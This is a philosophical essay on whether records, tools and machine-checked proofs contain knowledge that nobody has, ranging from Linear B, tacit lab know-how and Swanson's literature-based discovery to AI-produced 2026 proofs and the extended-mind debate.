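The Phaistos Disk, a clay disk from Crete with 241 stamped impressions of 45 different signs, shows how much freedom this leaves. Altuntaş describes an experiment by the linguist Brent Davis, who began with 15 signs that resemble signs in Linear A, then looked for sounds for the other 30 that would make the disk as much like Linear A as possible. With those sounds, 108 of the disk's 115 different pairs of neighbouring signs also occur in Linear A words. Davis says this is not a decipherment, because he chose the sound values to get a close match. Ventris's readings of the Pylos tablet are much better evidence, because he had settled his sound values without it.

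### Was it in the tablets all along?

In the Linear B tablets, Ventris read about a goatherd who looked after someone else's animals. Nobody had known about this arrangement for more than three thousand years. Was the knowledge in the tablets the whole time?

There is good reason to say that it was, since Ventris added nothing to the clay and could have misread it. Suppose, though, that Greek had died out in antiquity and left no other texts. The tablets would have the same marks, but we would probably be as unable to read them as we are to read Linear A. Whether they can be understood therefore depends on other things, including Greek literature and the names of Cretan towns. In the same way, a key can no longer open a door once somebody destroys the lock, although the key itself has not changed.

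What a text means is different from what anyone can find out about it. Cretan scribes and their colleagues fixed the meaning of their tablets by how they used the signs, and later losses cannot change that. Likewise, if a fire destroys the only copy of a will, it is still true that the will left the house to somebody. A Linear A tablet can still record who received the wine, even if nobody will ever be able to read the names correctly.

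This saves the idea that unread tablets have content, but it fits poorly with Popper's definition of a book, because the content now comes from past users rather than possible future ones. Popper could correctly reply that anyone who knew the Minoan language would understand Linear A, but the surviving tablets don't provide that knowledge. Peirce's account needs something similar, since a sign's interpretant will be right only if the interpreter has the right habits.

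So the Linear B tablets recorded who looked after the goats even when no one could read them, but they contained only part of the evidence that let Ventris learn this.

### What the instructions left out

Readers may know the language and the subject and still be unable to do what a text describes. In *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied physicists who were trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser first built at a laboratory in Quebec. He interviewed physicists at about a dozen laboratories in Britain and North America and traced who had learned from whom. As far as he could find, nobody had built a working laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already made one work. Contact with a go-between who had only heard or read about it was not enough.

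In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gave an example of what the written sources left out. The circuit diagram showed a capacitor connected to the laser's top electrode. The capacitor was large and heavy, so a physicist who had only the diagram would put it on the bench and run a lead up to the electrode. Someone who had visited a working laser would instead build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

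The difference matters because at atmospheric pressure the discharge quickly turns into an arc, like a small lightning bolt, so the energy has to get into the gas very fast. A capacitor's discharge takes a time of about

π√(LC)

where C is the capacitance and L is the inductance of the circuit. A longer lead has more inductance and so slows the discharge down. The lines in a circuit diagram show what to connect to what, but their length has no meaning. A physicist could therefore follow the diagram exactly and build a laser that did not work.

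In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), Collins described a much longer delay. Physicists who design gravitational-wave detectors want materials that vibrate for a long time after someone strikes them. They measure this by the quality factor,

Q = πfτ

where f is the frequency of the vibration and τ is the time it takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its original size. A crystal that vibrates 30,000 times a second and has a Q of 100 million needs about eighteen minutes. Russian physicists had reported very high values for sapphire some twenty years earlier, but nobody in the West managed to repeat the measurements until the summer of 1999.

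The hard part was hanging the crystal so that the thread took almost no energy from it. The choice of thread mattered, as did a trace of grease, which one Russian experimenter applied by drawing the thread across the skin. Success came at Glasgow University after members of the two groups had visited each other's laboratories. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge, which is skill that people haven't put fully into words, or can't. But as his title suggests, trust mattered too. A group that doubts a result has less reason to spend months trying to repeat it, so the twenty-year delay does not show how hard the technique was to put into words.

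### Could they have written it down?

One reply is that the physicists could have put all of this in writing. The capacitor lead supports this, because Collins has now described the problem in print and anyone who reads the interview will know to keep the lead short. In the sapphire paper, he distinguishes several reasons why people leave things out. They may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what a particular reader doesn't know. Some things are easier to point to than to describe, and some matter without anyone having noticed. In all these cases, someone could eventually produce better instructions, or at least a film.

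Collins also recognises abilities that people use without knowing how, such as forming grammatical sentences. A scientist may one day describe the process, but the description would not help a learner, just as the equations for balancing a bicycle do not teach anyone to ride. According to Taber's (2013) review of a later book, Collins places some tacit knowledge in society rather than in any individual. An example might be the meaning of "clean enough" in a particular kind of laboratory. People learn this by working with others who know it, and the standard can change after the author has finished writing.

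The reply seems right about most of the details that held up the laser builders, but a writer still has to choose what to include. The length of a lead is worth mentioning only if the reader might get it wrong, and the colour of the bench is not worth mentioning. Authors make these choices by imagining readers rather like themselves. People who came to our libraries after a catastrophe would be different readers, and they would have only what the authors had written, even if the authors could have included more.

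Still, Collins's findings do not show that the survivors would fail. The physicists he studied could visit a colleague, so few of them had reason to persist with the written sources for years. The group in Quebec built a laser without a working one to copy. Survivors could do the same by trial and error, and would know from the books that such a laser was possible. They would probably take longer to recover crafts that take a lifetime to master, like those the Tasmanians may have lost.

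### Stone tools

The makers of Oldowan tools, probably early humans of the species *Homo habilis*, struck sharp flakes from cobbles more than two million years ago and left no writing. Chakrabarty argues that the tools embody knowledge as "operational principles", a term the computer scientist Subrata Dasgupta uses for rules and procedures that help people make and modify things. The Oldowan principles concerned where to strike a stone, which stones to pick and what to do after a bad blow.

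Archaeologists recover such principles partly by making the tools themselves. Nicholas Toth ran thousands of trials at Koobi Fora in northern Kenya, using the kinds of stone the early toolmakers had. He found that to control the flake, the knapper needs an edge angle of less than 90 degrees, and the blow should land about a centimetre from that edge and pass through a thick part of the stone. He also compared the fractures left by several methods, such as hitting the stone with a hand-held hammerstone or striking it against a fixed anvil. Most of the tools at Koobi Fora match the hammerstone method, which was also the most efficient one for the local lava.

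The tools alone would not have shown how the makers chose their stones. Toth examined the gravel in the stream beds and found that more than 90 per cent of the cobbles were lava. Many had fine cracks from weathering, which make a cobble break unpredictably. Fragments from such cobbles are rare among the tools, so the makers could probably recognise a bad cobble and leave it alone. Toth could notice this scarcity only by comparing the tools with the gravel, which helped him rather as Greek helped Ventris decipher Linear B.

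Archaeologists can infer from tools only the least that the makers must have been able to do, which is called the minimum necessary competence. People who made simple stone flakes may also have made elaborate things from wood or hide that have since rotted away.

Chakrabarty's main reason for saying that the knowledge is in the tools is that archaeologists can decipher it there. But a geologist can work out which way a glacier moved from scratches on a boulder, and nobody would say that the boulder contains knowledge of glaciers. Chakrabarty could answer that the toolmakers, unlike the glacier, controlled what they were doing. At Hadar in Ethiopia, for instance, archaeologists have recovered cores on which a flake broke off badly and the maker then found a way to keep striking usable ones. That difference is real, but the skill belonged to the makers, and the cores are evidence of it.

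Toth used the tools as models to aim for and to check whether he had succeeded, but he learned the skill itself by striking a great many stones. His results are still a useful corrective to the story of the laser, because he learned to make the full range of Oldowan core forms without instructions or an Oldowan toolmaker to visit.

### Instruments that know?

In *Thing Knowledge* (2004), the philosopher Davis Baird similarly argues that scientific instruments bear knowledge themselves, and don't just help people produce or express theories. One of his examples is a small device that Michael Faraday built in 1821, in which a wire carrying a current circles a magnet. Faraday sent copies to other scientists, who could make the wire move even if they disagreed about why it did. Baird holds that the device carried knowledge of how to produce this motion, with or without a theory to explain it.

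An instrument cannot be true or justified in the way a belief can, and Baird suggests that working reliably takes the place of truth. Critics have objected that he does not properly explain what replaces justification. Chakrabarty thinks Baird could have avoided this problem by following Popper more strictly, since Popper did not require objective knowledge to be justified. But Popper did not require it to be true either. Anyone who strictly applied Popper's view to machines would have to count a perpetual-motion machine as objective knowledge along with Faraday's motor, whereas Baird's test is meant to exclude machines that do not work.

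Baird is right that a device can preserve things its makers never wrote down. For example, a finished TEA laser has a short capacitor lead whether or not its builders knew that the length mattered. But it also has a bench of a certain length, paint of a certain colour and hundreds of other features, and an inspector cannot tell by looking which of them the laser needs. The diagram leaves out nearly all of these features. Someone who had both the diagram and the laser could learn more than from either alone, and could also lengthen the lead to see whether the laser stopped working.

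Experiments like this are possible because electricity and stone behave now as they did when people made the devices. The meaning of a written word depends on a convention, which can disappear along with the people who followed it. Some machines can therefore be easier to interpret than texts in an unknown language. The Antikythera mechanism, a geared device that divers recovered from an ancient Greek shipwreck in 1901, has a wheel with 223 teeth. Eclipses recur in a cycle of 223 lunar months, so astronomers could recognise the wheel's purpose from the number of teeth. The mechanism's Greek inscriptions also helped them.

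## Can a literature contain knowledge that nobody has?

The scribes who wrote the Linear B tablets presumably knew what they were recording, but in *Objective Knowledge*, Popper described books whose contents nobody has ever known. In his example, a computer calculates logarithms to fifty decimal places and prints them in a series of volumes. Libraries take copies, but the volumes are too cumbersome to use, so years pass before anyone opens one, and nobody will ever look at many of the figures. Popper held that each figure still contains objective knowledge, and he had no interest in whether he was entitled to call it that.

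Each figure expresses a theorem. The entry 0.30103 for the logarithm of 2 means that raising 10 to the power 0.30103 gives 2, apart from rounding. A reader can check this roughly with whole numbers. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, a little more than 10³, the logarithm must be a little more than 3/10. Since 2¹³ is 8,192, less than 10⁴, the logarithm must be less than 4/13, or about 0.308. Higher powers of 2 can bring these bounds as close together as the reader wants.

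So an unread entry is right or wrong whether or not anyone looks at it, which fits Popper's view. But the same is true of logarithms that the computer never calculated. On his own view, those logarithms belonged to World 3 as soon as people had defined logarithms, because they follow from the definition. Printing the volumes therefore added nothing to objective knowledge. It only let readers look up a figure in a minute instead of calculating it. It seems simpler to call the volumes a means of getting knowledge, which leaves nothing about them unexplained.

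Logarithms are an easy case, though, because anyone who needs one knows where to look it up. Saying what a library contains is harder when nobody knows there is anything to look for.

### Fish oil and cold fingers

*Fish oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson, 1986) described a real case of this kind. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, took his framework from Popper. In a companion essay, he imagined one group of researchers publishing evidence that A causes B and another publishing evidence that B causes C. If nobody reads both, nobody will see the reason to think A causes C, even though all the evidence needed is in print. Swanson added that there may always be more such pairs, because nobody can prove a search has found everything relevant, just as, for Popper, nobody can prove a scientific theory.

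Swanson's argument concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which the small arteries in the fingers and toes close up in the cold, and the skin turns white and numb.

1. Fish oil in the diet makes blood less viscous, makes platelets less likely to clump and makes blood vessels less ready to constrict. He had 25 articles on these effects.
2. People with Raynaud's syndrome tend to have viscous blood, platelets that clump easily and vessels that constrict too readily. He had 34 articles on this.
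3. So fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome.

The two groups of authors did not cite each other. Spasser (1997), in *The enacted fate of undiscovered public knowledge*, calls such literatures "bibliographically noninteractive". He also found that Swanson's work had attracted a good deal of attention in library and information science.

The conclusion does not follow logically from the two sets of findings, because fish oil might also do something else that makes the attacks worse. Correlations show how weak such a chain can be. If A and B have a correlation of r, and B and C have a correlation of s, then the correlation between A and C can be as low as

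rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

When r and s are both 0.7, which is high for medical data, this comes to −0.02. The two ends of the chain can therefore be unrelated even when both links are strong.

It took a trial to test whether fish oil helps people with Raynaud's. In 1989 the physicians DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah reported giving 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil, without telling them which, and then exposing their hands to cold. After six weeks on fish oil, the typical time before an attack began had risen from about 31 minutes to about 47. The benefit appeared only in patients with primary Raynaud's, the kind that occurs without another disease. Eleven of these patients on fish oil had an attack in the first cold test, and in five of them the cold no longer caused one at a later visit. The same was true of one of the nine such patients on olive oil. These numbers are small. If fish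 oil did nothing and six of the twenty patients were going to improve anyway, chance would put at least five of those six in the fish-oil group about 12 per cent of the time.

In 1988 Swanson made a similar case for magnesium and migraine, this time with eleven connections. For example, a lack of magnesium can make blood vessels go into spasm, and magnesium partly blocks the action of calcium, as some migraine drugs do. Eleven connections make a stronger case than one, because a hidden effect that breaks one may not break the others. Two German trials in 1996 nevertheless had conflicting results. In one, the frequency of attacks fell by 42 per cent on magnesium and 16 per cent on a placebo. The other found no benefit. The American Academy of Neurology rated magnesium "probably effective" in 2012. The physiologist Burton Altura had already suggested in 1985 that magnesium might work against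 migraine, so the idea was not wholly undiscovered.

In 1985, the medical literature contained good evidence about fish oil and good evidence about Raynaud's syndrome, which together were a reason to run a trial. "Undiscovered public knowledge" seems too strong a name for that. Popper would not have minded the uncertainty, but his argument for knowledge without a knower relied on the logical consequences of published theories, and Swanson's hypothesis was not a consequence of anything in print. At most, the articles supported the hypothesis before anyone noticed that they did.

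### Looking for connections by machine

Swanson found his first example by luck, because he happened to be reading about both subjects. In the 1990s he and Neil Smalheiser, a medical researcher, wrote a program called Arrowsmith to reduce the need for luck. A user who suspects a link between A and C gives the program both literatures, and it lists the words and phrases that occur in the titles of both. The user then looks through the list for a plausible B.

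Starting from C alone is more ambitious, because the program has to propose A as well. If a disease has links to 200 intermediate terms, and each of those has links to 200 substances, there may be up to 40,000 candidates. Suppose 40 of them deserve a trial, and a very good program keeps 90 per cent of those and rejects 99 per cent of the rest. The user will still get 36 good suggestions mixed with about 400 bad ones.

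Later systems do not need an explicit list of intermediate terms. In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a program on 3.3 million abstracts, mostly about materials. It represented each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Some materials ended up close to the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity, although no abstract had mentioned them together. To test the method, the researchers trained the program only on abstracts from before a given year. Its top fifty suggestions were about eight times as likely as other unstudied materials to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. This test measures how well the program predicted what researchers would study, which is not quite the same as predicting what would work.

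According to the trade publication R&D World, Google says that its Co-Scientist system took two days to produce a hypothesis that matched a mechanism a team at Imperial College London had spent years establishing. The mechanism is how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. The team had reported in 2023 that these pieces of DNA use the tails of viruses to spread, so much of the answer was already published. This makes the result less surprising but a better example of Swanson's idea.

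Similar things happen in mathematics. Scientific American describes an AI proof that combined methods people had already tried and got slightly further with them. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland suggests in the article that experts and students may neglect a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so a proof can stay within reach without anyone finding it. Unlike Swanson's conclusion, a mathematical one needs no clinical trial, because it is true if it follows, and a machine can check whether it does.

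### A proof that people had not yet understood

The clearest examples date from the autumn of 2026. The problem called 3-SAT asks whether there is a way to make a formula such as

(x or y or not z) and (not x or z or w)

true by setting each letter to true or false. With n letters there are 2ⁿ settings to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that there is some fixed number c, greater than zero, such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2ᶜⁿ. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm takes time of about

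2^(K·n·log log n/√(log n))

for some constant K. Dividing the exponent by n leaves K·log log n/√(log n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. However small c is, the exponent must eventually fall below cn.

Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every setting unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ letters and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The refutation therefore has no practical use so far, and almost all of its value lies in what people learn from it.

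Anthropic refuted the hypothesis separately. According to *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), one of the company's Claude models found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, while writing 14 million tokens, or short pieces of text. The repository that hosts the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts". OpenAI announced its own proof on 26 October. By 28 October the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler one, and Cook (2026) reported another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Popper thought it typical of World 3 objects that people who had nothing to do with the original idea can improve them. In this case, people improved a proof that no person had come up with.

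Before the simpler proofs appeared, OpenAI had a version of its proof in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules. Somebody who understood the formal statement and had good reason to trust Lean could know that the hypothesis was false without following the proof, much as a sailor can know the time of high water without knowing harmonic analysis. Fortnow took a similar view on 28 October. He had not verified the proof, but he thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast".

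Someone still has to read the formal statement. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) points out that Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but people have to check that the definitions mean what they should. The Lean theorem has (log log n)² in the exponent where OpenAI's manuscript has log log n. Szeider read the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with this slightly weaker bound, which still refutes the hypothesis. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper announced. For Anthropic's refutation, AI models also compared the Lean proof with the printed one, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was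 Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

Understanding why the hypothesis is false takes longer. Henry Yuen proved part of a theorem about quantum games in 2016, and an OpenAI model later proved the rest. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the model's proof is correct, partly because there is said to be a Lean version, but he expects to need time to digest it. People also checked proofs without understanding them before AI. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When his supervisor asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing".

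The gap is much wider for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In November 2026 Anthropic's models proved a generalised version of the conjecture. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the length of the proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about twenty months. Novaknown reports that six checking programs accept the proof and that no human has read it.

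Many people therefore know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, although nobody knows why. Their knowledge is in their heads, but they could not have it without the files and the machines that checked them, so the case strongly supports the dependence claim. The proof must also contain a great many intermediate theorems, each with a checked proof, and nobody has read most of these theorems. They are like Popper's unread logarithms, except that nobody could work them out by hand in an afternoon.

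### Who knew?

Arguably, a finding is knowledge from the moment it is recorded. Wilson (1977) held in *Public Knowledge, Private Ignorance* that the public stock of knowledge leaves out much of what individuals know, because they never publish it, but can also include things that no individual knows. A discovery from a hundred years ago may still be part of what is known about the world, even if nobody now alive has looked at the record of it.

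Wilson's example is persuasive, but somebody did once make that discovery and presumably had reasons for believing it, whereas nobody has ever believed most of the intermediate theorems. His view is hard to extend to them mainly because a record also contains mistakes. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in early October, and Novaknown reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error. If all 722 were knowledge, the word covers mistakes. If only the correct ones were, then until someone noticed the error, the manuscripts contained knowledge that nobody could tell apart from mistakes, and it is hard to see what calling it knowledge adds to calling it true. Machine checking weakens this objection, because a Lean proof has already passed a test that excludes such errors, but the 38 files with the wrong theorem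 show that the objection remains.

A more cautious view is that an unread proof is only evidence from which somebody could later gain knowledge. OpenAI took roughly this position in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, where it called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" for people to convert into understanding. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which mathematicians wrote after a survey that received more than 600 replies, also treats human understanding as a later step. It states the traditional norm that authors should understand their own arguments, and gives separate rules for papers "not yet understood by anybody".

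"Data" is an odd word for a proof, because a correct proof settles its theorem, while a thermometer reading doesn't settle which theory is right. A reader has only to follow the proof, or to trust someone who has. The cautious view also implies that knowledge of a published discovery ends when the last person who remembers it dies, and begins again when a student opens the old journal, even though scientists could have looked it up at any time in between. Defenders of the view can accept this and say that the record lasted but the knowledge did not, and the facts don't contradict them. But they then have little to say about how a science differs from its individual scientists taken together.

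The philosopher Alexander Bird tried to explain that difference in a 2010 paper on social knowing. In his example, a Dr N. publishes a minor discovery in a journal. Dr N. and the paper's few readers then die or forget it, and much later a researcher who needs the result finds it by an ordinary search. Bird argues that the scientific community knew the result throughout, even while no individual did, with the journal serving roughly as its memory. On his account, a community knows something if its institutions produce it as a statement, filter such statements for truth, for instance by peer review, and make it available for further research or action.

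This handles Swanson's case well. In 1985 medical researchers as a community knew what fish oil does to blood and what is unusual about the blood of Raynaud's patients. They did not know that fish oil might help, because no journal had published that statement. In the same way, a person can remember two facts without putting them together. Bird can also explain why publication matters. Anthropic's algorithm was in a company's files from 16 October, where other computer scientists could not use it. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, notes that a group working on one of OpenAI's physics results decided to write up the work themselves instead of releasing the AI's text, which means the community does not yet have that text either.

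The difficulty lies in the word "available". According to Novaknown, 14 of the 32 AI solutions to Paul Erdős's problems that the mathematician Terence Tao tracked turned out to be in earlier papers. Mathematicians had published those answers but were still treating the problems as unsolved. If they collectively knew the answers, then they spent years trying to find out something they already knew. Bird could reply that the answers were not really available, since ordinary searches did not turn them up. But then a better search engine could give mathematicians new knowledge before any of them had used it.

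The philosopher Jennifer Lackey raises a related objection, that knowledge should be able to guide what its owner does. A doctor who prescribes the wrong drug because she has never heard of Dr N. acts in ignorance, and so does the hospital that employs her, regardless of what the journal contains.

Bird's account is still the most useful of these for the recent proofs, provided "available" means that people can in fact find a result and use it. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis met that condition almost at once. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, the post on Computational Complexity listed results that had lost their support and mentioned a new theorem, by Bernardo Subercaseaux, about simulating one kind of computing machine on another. The truth of the Riemann hypothesis also meets the condition, since number theorists can now build on it. Most of the 17.4 million lines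 do not meet it, because nobody yet knows which of them would be worth finding.

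## Is a notebook part of its owner's mind?

Bird thought of a journal as roughly the memory of a scientific community. In *The extended mind*, Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) had already made a bolder claim about individuals, that a notebook can literally hold some of its owner's beliefs. Clark's name comes first because he believed this more firmly than Chalmers did.

### Inga's memory and Otto's notebook

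Andy Clark and David Chalmers's paper "The Extended Mind" discusses thinking before it turns to belief. In the computer game Tetris, blocks fall down the screen and the player has to fit them into gaps. A player can imagine a block turned on its side, or press a button that turns it. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with the button, including the time to choose the button. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a block fits, before deciding where to put it.

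Clark and Chalmers imagined a future player with a brain implant that turns the image as fast as the button does. We would presumably count what the implant does as part of the player's thinking, and the button does the same thing outside the skull. They generalised this into what philosophers now call the *parity principle*. If part of the world does something we would readily call part of a cognitive process had it happened in the head, it is part of that process.

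Clark and Chalmers use two characters in their example for belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street too.

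1. Inga believed that the museum is on 53rd Street before she called the address to mind.
2. What makes stored information a belief is its role in guiding what a person does.
3. The entry in Otto's notebook plays the same role for him as Inga's memory plays for her.
4. So Otto believed that the museum is on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, and part of that belief was in the notebook.

The first premise is hard to deny, because if stored beliefs like Peirce's about prussic acid did not count, nobody would believe very much at any one moment. The second is a version of functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever does a certain job, no matter what it is made of. Most of the dispute is about the third premise.

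Clark and Chalmers considered several differences between Otto and Inga and thought them all shallow. Someone could steal Otto's notebook, but Inga could also lose her memory through surgery or drink. Otto cannot consult his notebook in the shower, but Inga cannot consult her memory while she sleeps either. Otto has to use his eyes, but so in a way does the robot in *The Terminator*, whose memories are displayed in its field of vision, and we still say that it remembers.

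Not every notebook qualifies as part of its owner's mind. Clark and Chalmers picked out four features of Otto's case. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, and he automatically trusts what he reads. He also consciously accepted the information earlier, which is why it is in the notebook. They were confident that the first three features matter but called the fourth arguable, because a person might acquire a belief without consciously accepting it, for example through subliminal perception.

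### A larger knower or no knower

Popper would regard the content of the entry in Otto's notebook as objective knowledge whether or not anyone uses it, whereas Clark and Chalmers consider the entry a belief only because of what Otto does with it.

Suppose one page of Otto's notebook lists the museum on 53rd Street, another lists his dentist there, and Otto has never connected the two. The entries imply that the museum and the dentist are on the same street, and Popper would count this implication as part of the notebook's content. Clark and Chalmers need not say that Otto believes it, because he has never accepted it and could not read it at a glance on any page.

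Popper held that a theory belongs to World 3 and is distinct from the paper that embodies it, whereas on Clark and Chalmers's account Otto's belief consists partly of the ink in his notebook. Of the two views, only Clark and Chalmers's could therefore locate knowledge physically in an artifact, and only while the artifact has an owner who uses it.

A materialist who rejects Popper's World 3 can accept that Otto's memory is partly on paper, since brains and notebooks are both physical. A follower of Popper can say that all Otto's beliefs are in his head, and that he consults the objective knowledge in his notebook.

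### The pencil and the inkstand

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue that a thing can interact closely with a mind without being part of it. The nerves that lead to a muscle make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle. To parody Clark's view, Adams and Aizawa ask why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and give as his answer, "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." They use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that a thing is part of a mind because it interacts closely with it.

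Clark replied with a matching joke, in which a nerve cell in a monkey's visual cortex thinks there is a spiral because it is coupled to the monkey. No single cell thinks, but the cell is still part of a system that does. Clark said that he and Chalmers had asked when a thing becomes part of a cognitive system, not when it is cognitive by itself. They had set conditions because they never held that just any coupling was enough.

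This deals with the joke, but Adams and Aizawa also distinguish an extended cognitive system from extended cognition, a point that Shapiro (2009) singles out in *Review of F. Adams, K. Aizawa, The bounds of cognition*. A car's exhaust pipe is part of the system that drives the car, but it produces no power. Similarly, a pencil could be part of a system that thinks even if no thinking happens in the pencil. The distinction is less of a problem for Otto's case, which is about a stored belief. Like a closed notebook, a stored belief need not do anything until its owner has a use for it.

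Jerry Fodor asked in *Where is my mind*, published in the London Review of Books, whether minds literally have parts. If they don't, neither a notebook nor a lobe of the brain is part of a mind. Clark avoids this problem by talking about cognitive systems, which plainly have parts, but this also makes the conclusion less startling.

Adams and Aizawa think we need a test for which processes are cognitive. They propose that a cognitive process must involve *non-derived content*, which is meaning that does not come from social convention. The figure 53 in Otto's notebook means fifty-three because of how people use numerals. They argue that brain states must get their meaning in some other way, since people cannot pick out a particular brain state and agree on what it will mean. Clark objected that people can think by imagining Venn diagrams, whose overlapping circles have a conventional meaning.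 Adams and Aizawa answered that the convention fixes what circles on paper mean, but that a mental picture of them may still get its meaning naturally.

Even if they are right, the test may not exclude Otto. They deny that every part of a cognitive process must have non-derived content, and when Otto looks up the address, the process includes his reading and understanding of the page. They could reply that while the notebook is shut, the entry is all there is to his supposed belief. But Clark and Chalmers said only that the belief is *partly* in the notebook, and the rest would be Otto's standing habit of looking there. Peirce would have rejected the distinction between derived and non-derived content, because he held that thoughts, like marks on paper, get their meaning from the signs that interpret them.

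The case for counting Peirce's stolen inkstand as part of his mind is weaker than the case for Otto's notebook. The theft shows only that Peirce's discussion depended on ink. An inkstand holds no information to look up or trust, so it fails Clark and Chalmers's conditions for belief. It does not count as part of the mind under the parity principle either. If brains needed a reservoir of fluid to lay down memories, we would class that fluid with blood sugar, as a supply that thinking uses up.

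Zed Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, but they add the condition that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what it represents. Otto's case does not obviously meet this condition. If the museum turns out to be somewhere else, Otto may admit the mistake and cross out the entry, but then Otto alone seems to take responsibility, rather than Otto and the notebook together.

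### The same facts with less

The philosopher Robert Rupert argued in 2004 that *embedded cognition*, a more modest view, explains everything the extended mind was supposed to explain. It holds that thinking goes on inside the body but relies heavily on things outside it, which is in effect the dependence claim without the extension claim. On this view, Otto believes that the address is in his notebook, and he comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street only after he reads it there.

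Clark and Chalmers anticipated this description and said that it takes "one step too many". Nobody explains Inga's walk by saying that she believed the address was in her memory, so they see no need to mention the notebook when explaining Otto's. One reply is that mentioning the notebook also explains things Otto does that Inga, who relies on her memory, doesn't need to do. He pats his pocket before he leaves the house, turns back if it is empty, and looks for a street lamp if he gets lost at night.

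Rupert also pointed out that human memory has peculiarities that notebooks lack. Someone who has learned to pair a name with one word takes longer to learn to pair it with another, because the old pairing interferes. People also remember a pair of words better if they have thought up the connection themselves. But Otto can cross out 53 and write 54 in a moment, and he can read an entry he copied as easily as one he thought up. Psychologists who treated notebooks as memory would have to give up such generalisations or restrict them to brains.

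Clark answered that a Martian whose memory lacked these peculiarities would still remember things. In his view, something counts as memory because of its broad role, which is to store information and make it available to guide action.

But beliefs also affect one another, as the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf pointed out. If Inga hears that the museum has closed for repairs, she will usually stop expecting to meet a friend in its café on Thursday. Otto may write down the closure on one page, leave the plan to meet his friend on another, and set off on Thursday anyway. Inga sometimes misses such connections too, so the difference is one of degree, though a large one. This difference casts more doubt on the third premise than the notebook's location does, because responding to new information is part of how beliefs guide action.

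Some of the disagreement is about words. Clark and Chalmers recommended using "belief" in a way that includes the entry in Otto's notebook, because it would make explanations simpler. They did not claim that people ordinarily use the word that way. Someone who doesn't adopt this usage can still predict where Otto will walk.

Other defenders of the extended mind have given up the comparison with Inga's memory. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, describes this "second wave", which emphasises tools that do what the brain does badly. Actors at the Globe Theatre, for example, kept an enormous number of parts ready with the help of props, diagrams of the plot and the layout of the stage. John Sutton wrote that such aids are "nothing like" the internal workings of memory. *Enacting Media* recounts that he used the idea of exosomatic memory to argue that external aids complement the brain.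 Rupert's list of differences is no objection to this version. But its defenders cannot use the third premise, so they need some other reason to say that the stage was part of the actors' memory and not just an excellent aid to it.

### How far would the mind spread?

If a notebook can be part of a mind, perhaps a phone can too, along with everything it can access. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of their conditions, unless its user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Many people now fit that description better than almost anyone did then.

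A tide table raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a sailor keeps the table within reach, never leaves harbour without consulting it and believes whatever it gives. The table then meets the first three conditions. If those are enough, the sailor already believes every entry for next year without having read any of them, which is very hard to accept. The fourth condition excludes the unread entries, because the sailor has never consciously accepted them. So Clark and Chalmers need the condition they were least sure of. They could say that the sailor accepted the whole table on buying it, but then anyone could acquire thousands of beliefs by buying an encyclopedia.

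In 2009 Mark Sprevak used Clark's Martian to make a similar point. A Martian could be born with stores of information that it had not yet used, and we might still count them as part of its mind. By the parity principle, the unopened books on my shelves would then be part of my mind. Sprevak took this as a reason to doubt functionalism. It could also be a reason to doubt that the role of memory is as broad as Clark needs.

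Clark and Chalmers allowed that other people could also be part of a person's mind. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's memory might do for the other what the notebook does for Otto.

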